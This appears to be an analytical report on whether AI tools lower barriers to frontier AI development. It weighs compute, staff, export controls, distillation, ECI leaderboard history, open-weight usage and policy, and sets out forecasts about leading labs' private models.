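Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI researchers' use of agents has recently doubled at about that rate. The amount of agent work that the world's chips can support is growing much more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, it grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Monthly doubling would multiply use by 4.6 in little more than two months, so it can't last long unless research takes chips away from other work.

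### Competition for staff

Salaries are a small expense compared with chips. A hundred junior researchers at $350,000 each would cost $35 million a year, less than 1% of what Anthropic spent on training in 2025. A well-funded newcomer can afford that, but it will find it much harder to hire the few people who have trained frontier models, because the leading labs pay very large sums to keep them or recruit them from each other.

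DeepSeek pays junior staff less than the American leaders do, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI thinks this helps explain why the great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But experienced people sometimes move from leaders to followers and take their know-how with them, as some have from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI.

AI agents reduce the number of engineers a newcomer needs, but they haven't replaced the most valuable researchers. OpenAI's staff still credit people with most of the central ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra, although some pretraining researchers developed ideas in conversation with an agent.

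### Chips that money can't easily buy

American export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers can rent chips abroad or smuggle them in, but a large gap remains. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent overseas, by an estimate from the think tank IFP cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. IFP calculates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The lag formula, with the yearly growth rate of 11.25 from Genewein and colleagues' estimates, gives nearly the same answer:

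log 16 / log 11.25 = 1.15 years, or about 14 months

IFP estimates that distillation cuts the 13-month lag by about half, to about six and a half months, which is close to the seven that Epoch AI observed. If leaders blocked distillation completely, the lag could double. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that hiding its models' reasoning and detecting attempts to copy it have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but the company expects attackers to find ways around these measures.

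Export controls could become stricter. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes people in Washington who want to extend America's lead so that the country can slow its own AI development without falling behind. Epoch AI thinks the gap between the US and China is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because Chinese chipmakers can't quickly replace what the controls keep out. It is much less certain about the longer term.

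Memory shortages affect developers everywhere, and large models such as Kimi K3 need a lot of memory. Supply agreements and committed AI orders now take about half of the available capacity, according to a forecast by the market researcher IDC that Android Authority reported in December 2026. Large buyers with such agreements are partly protected from the shortage, but a newcomer without one probably has to pay more or wait.

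### Which barriers AI tools can lower

AI tools reduce some of these costs much more than others. From the largest reduction to the smallest, the likely order is:

1. **Engineering work.** Agents can write and repair code, monitor training runs and adapt known methods. A small team can now do work that used to need a much larger one, though someone still has to check the results.

2. **Data and training environments.** AI models can write examples, grade answers and build practice tasks. OpenAI's agents still succeed alone at only 29% of jobs that involve building environments. Followers can also save money by waiting, since ChinaTalk notes that suppliers often sell the newest datasets and environments far more cheaply some months later.

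3. **Know-how.** Agents can explain and apply published methods, which helps a newcomer more than an expert. They can't tell it what the leaders have kept secret, and they are less reliable at choosing what to work on.

4. **Compute for a given capability.** AI tools can make training more efficient, as Moonshot's agent did when it sped up the programs that run on its chips. The saving may be smaller for developers that train small models, and the leaders can use better methods too.

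5. **Compute for experiments.** Better judgement can save many failed tests, and TasteVal's best model used chips more efficiently than human experts. But agents also propose and run more experiments, so a developer may end up needing more chips. This barrier would move up the list if small tests became a reliable guide to large models.

6. **The supply of chips and the money to buy them.** A coding agent can't lift an export control or end a memory shortage. It can help a company earn revenue, but the leaders already have far more of that, and heavy use of agents adds to a newcomer's costs.

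## Who has led, and whether that is likely to change

AI tools could make frontier systems cheaper to build without changing who leads. Epoch AI's capability index, the ECI, scores models released since the start of 2023 on one scale, so their developers can be ranked over time. The table shows each time a different company took first place, based on scores as of 1 September 2026.

| First place from | Company | Model | ECI | Margin over previous leader | Days the company stayed first |
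|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 126.2 | – | 352 |
| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 0.3 | 40 |
| 9 April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 1.1 | 72 |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 1.2 | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 136.6 | 6.6 | 200 |
| 31 March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 2.0 | 16 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 216 |
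| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 2.8 | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 2.0 | 180 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0.8 | 84, up to 1 September |

The lead changed nine times, but only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held it. OpenAI led for about 80% of the period, Anthropic for 16% and Google for 3%.

Individual models now lose the lead much faster than GPT-4 did, but companies hold it longer than individual models do. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models between GPT-4 and June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times and as a sign of much fiercer competition. In the September scores, however, eight of the 17 were OpenAI models that replaced another OpenAI model. The median stay for a company was 12 weeks, and OpenAI's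 most recent stay lasted almost six months and included four models.

Most of the changes were also close. Only o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, took the lead by more than three points. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, and it recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks, which can reverse a close result. In an earlier version of the index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, so OpenAI would have kept first place in June 2026. The index also has no score for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April, so Anthropic may have taken the lead two months earlier than the table shows.

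The leading model can differ between indexes. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 took first place on a composite of ten tests, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. On the ECI, it was 0.1 points behind GPT-5.2 Pro, and OpenAI released the higher-scoring GPT-5.3 Codex the same day.

On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 for first place on the Intelligence Index. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's best model second.

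### How close newcomers have come

No newcomer, Chinese company or open-weight model has held first place on the ECI. The table shows how far five challengers were from first place at release.

| Model | Developer | Released | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI (newcomer) | July 2025 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open-weight) | Meta | July 2024 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (open-weight) | Alibaba (China) | July 2025 | 2.7 |
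| DeepSeek-R1 (open-weight) | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 3.0 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Moonshot (China) | July 2026 | 5.2 |

Grok 4 scored so close to OpenAI's o3-pro that xAI may have had the better model. Kimi K3 was almost twice as far from first place as Alibaba's model had been a year earlier. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, Kimi K3 could handle tasks about half as long as those Claude Fable 5 could handle.

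The order below first place has changed a great deal. This table compares each company's best model with the leader's on two dates a year apart, again using the September 2026 scores.

| Company | Points behind, 1 September 2025 | Points behind, 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.6 | 0 (leader) |
| OpenAI | 0 (leader) | 0.8 |
| Moonshot | 9.4 | 5.2 |
| Google | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Alibaba | 5.2 | 6.1 |
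| xAI | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| Meta | 17.0 | 7.3 |

Among these eight companies, Anthropic rose from fifth to first and Moonshot from seventh to third, while xAI fell from second to sixth. Moonshot's lead over Google may have been temporary, because Google's best-scoring model at the time came from its smaller, cheaper Flash line, and Google had released two Gemini 4 models by late November.

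The companies behind the leader have moved closer to one another but not to the leader. In September 2026, six of them were within 2.2 points of each other, but the median gap to the leader was 6.1 points, up from 5.6 a year earlier. Customers therefore had more developers of nearly equal quality to choose from, though none of the six had caught up with Anthropic or OpenAI.

### What counts as leading

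Kimi K3 reached first place on the coding leaderboard of Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. But seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic had higher ECI scores on the day K3 came out, and Moonshot itself ranked K3 below the best models from both companies. Similarly, xAI's Grok 3 topped Arena's ranking in February 2025, although its ECI score was 3.6 points below that of OpenAI's o1.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Arena's voters judge what they can see in a short trial, such as whether a web page looks right and its buttons work. They are less likely to find out whether the code would still work after months of changes in a large company's software. The ECI averages over many skills, so a specialised model can score low on it despite being excellent in its own field, as Epoch AI points out. Moonshot could therefore lead in the kind of coding Arena's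 users ask for and still be behind in general capability.

With so many leaderboards, a company close behind the leaders is also quite likely to come first on at least one. If it had a 10% chance of topping each of 20 independent leaderboards, its chance of topping at least one would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Real leaderboards overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a single first place is still weak evidence that a company has reached the frontier.

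A company can also lead on price or size. GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index at about 40% of the cost per task, so OpenAI had the better offer for many customers. Thinking Machines, the newcomer whose first model was well short of the frontier, released a small open-weight model, Inkling 2 Mini, in November. It scored only 20 on the same index, but no model that used as few parameters per token scored higher. Epoch AI suggests that Chinese developers may also compete on low cost instead of trying to build the most capable models.

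### Usage and revenue

Open-weight models look far more successful when measured by use. On OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many developers, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens in August 2026 had open weights.

Closed models led by a wide margin in revenue, however, with their providers taking 96% of the money spent through OpenRouter between May and September 2025. The usage and revenue figures are about a year apart, so the revenue share may have changed, but open-weight models can easily have high use and low revenue if their prices are low. If they processed half of all tokens and earned 4% of the revenue, their average price per token would be 1/24 that of closed models.

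OpenRouter's customers aren't typical either. Epoch AI warns that OpenRouter's rankings are misleading because most people who use Claude probably get it elsewhere. Some organisations also run open-weight models on their own machines, and OpenRouter can't count that use.

Revenue probably matters more than token volume in determining who will lead, because it pays for chips and research. If a developer gives away its weights, other companies may earn much of the money from running them. But wide use could help a follower attract investors, customers and researchers, and cheap models could force the leaders to lower their prices.

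### Whether private models will widen the lead

Some forecasters expect the leaders to extend their lead by using AI researchers that nobody else can buy. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimates a more than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement. He argues that AI mostly advances when people make a working system larger, see what breaks and fix it. AI could do much of this work without radically new ideas.

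One of his examples is a test in which Anthropic's models speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made the program 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Clark expects AI to train its own successor with smaller models first, because frontier models cost much more. He also warns that access to AI will be unequal if demand for it keeps exceeding the supply of compute. In that case, a company with its own chips could keep the best AI researchers for itself.

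The Institute for Progress (IFP) says that if a leading company's research accelerates, the gap between the models it uses internally and those the public can use could grow. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the leaders' gains from running more of the best AIs were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

However, automating research might not speed it up. IFP thinks full automation might only keep progress on its current trend. Data could run short, or skills that AI learns on problems with checkable answers might not carry over to messier work. Some participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues described also expected AI to get stuck on the hard tasks. Clark himself doesn't think AI can yet invent radical new ideas.

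If private models were already widening the lead, the best public scores should be rising faster and other developers should be falling further behind. The scores show no clear acceleration. The frontier rose by 6 ECI points a year before reasoning models arrived in September 2024 and has risen by a steady 14 a year since. Claude Fable 5 was only half a point above this trend line when it came out. IFP notes that Anthropic's own benchmarks put its Mythos models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

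The gaps between companies give the forecast a little more support. The third-place company trailed the leader by 4.2 points in September 2025 and by 5.2 points a year later. Anthropic also rose from fifth to first during the period in which METR found its progress had accelerated. But OpenAI stayed within a point of Anthropic, so any advantage from private models has so far gone to at least two companies.

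Public scores would miss most of the effect if the leaders kept their best models unreleased for longer. The forecast could therefore be right even though the record shows only a small change. The time between the end of training and release would be a better test, but companies rarely publish it.

### Whether followers will stay close

Other forecasts assume that followers can copy methods, distil stronger models and build on freely available weights. Gan's model of spillovers implies that a leader advancing at a steady speed can get only so far ahead, and Mozilla's trend lines imply that open-weight models will overtake closed ones.

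If spillovers are this strong, the gap to the leader should stay roughly steady and followers should bunch together. They should rarely take the lead, because they run out of things to copy as they catch up. The ECI record fits this well. The median gap changed by only half a point in a year, Meta and Moonshot joined the main group of followers, and no follower took the lead. Mozilla's more ambitious forecast has less support, since the best open-weight model in the September scores was still 5.2 points behind.

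The record doesn't show that spillovers caused this pattern. Followers also bought more chips and did their own research. Epoch AI guesses that the steady gap between American and Chinese models simply reflects a difference in total compute that has also stayed about the same.

Cheap open models also depend on companies' willingness to keep publishing them. In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay arguing that open-source AI was the way forward, but Meta later kept its newest models closed. Alibaba offered Qwen3.7-Max, its best model in May 2026, only as a service. The Chinese company Baidu moved the other way and published the weights of ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's success. If the strongest followers stopped publishing their models, they might stay close to the frontier themselves, but newcomers would have only older models to build on.

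Tang Jie, the chief executive of Z.ai, which trails the leader, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. On the ECI, DeepSeek and Moonshot got closer to the leader between the two September dates, while Alibaba fell slightly further behind.

### Whether chips will decide

Epoch AI expects compute to matter most in deciding who can compete at the frontier, because it doubts that copying and distillation can close a tenfold gap. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* applies the same reasoning to countries and attributes America's lead of about seven months to a roughly tenfold advantage in compute. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

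Under this forecast, who leads will depend on data centre construction and export controls. Epoch AI describes the American data centre programme as larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks. Leading laboratories will soon have sites that each cost tens of billions of dollars and hold millions of chips. The forecast implies that Chinese companies will fall further behind if they can't get chips at a similar rate, even with equally good researchers.

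If chips decide who leads, no company with few chips should ever have held first place. The record supports this, because the companies that have led, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all have very large supplies of compute, and no Chinese company has led.

Among companies that have plenty of chips, the number of chips predicts rank much less well. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, Grok 4 took almost eight times as much compute to train as GPT-5, yet it scored 3.1 points lower. GPT-4.5 took almost six times as much as GPT-5 and scored 12.4 points lower. Meta and xAI have both spent heavily on chips without holding first place. Moonshot's rank above them in September 2026 is also hard to explain by compute alone, unless it had access to many more chips than it has disclosed.

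These comparisons count only the compute used for one model, and a company's total supply may matter more because it includes the compute used for experiments. Even so, a large supply of chips seems necessary but not sufficient for first place.

Epoch AI doesn't rule out a follower taking the lead with a breakthrough as important as reasoning models. When o1-mini, a reasoning model, took the lead on the ECI, its margin was more than twice that of any other model that took the lead from another company. But that breakthrough came from OpenAI, which already had the chips and researchers to use it.

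### How policy could change the lead

Governments could strengthen or weaken the leaders' advantages. IFP recommends that the United States extend its lead by closing gaps in chip controls, helping companies resist distillation, protecting model weights from theft and ensuring it has enough electricity and data centres. These measures would reduce spillovers to Chinese followers and widen the US advantage in compute, so their effect would depend on how much spillovers and compute now affect the US lead.

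Slowing the leaders down could have the opposite effect. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. In IFP's version of pacing, companies that crossed a risk threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff from the most dangerous internal research to safety work, new applications and serving customers. That would limit the advantage they could gain from private models.

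If only the leaders slowed down, they could quickly lose first place. If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped improving and Moonshot kept gaining 14 points a year, Moonshot would close a gap of 5.2 points in about four and a half months. It would take longer if much of Moonshot's progress came from copying the leaders. IFP therefore says that policies should avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries, and it recommends developing technology to verify what other countries are doing with their chips.
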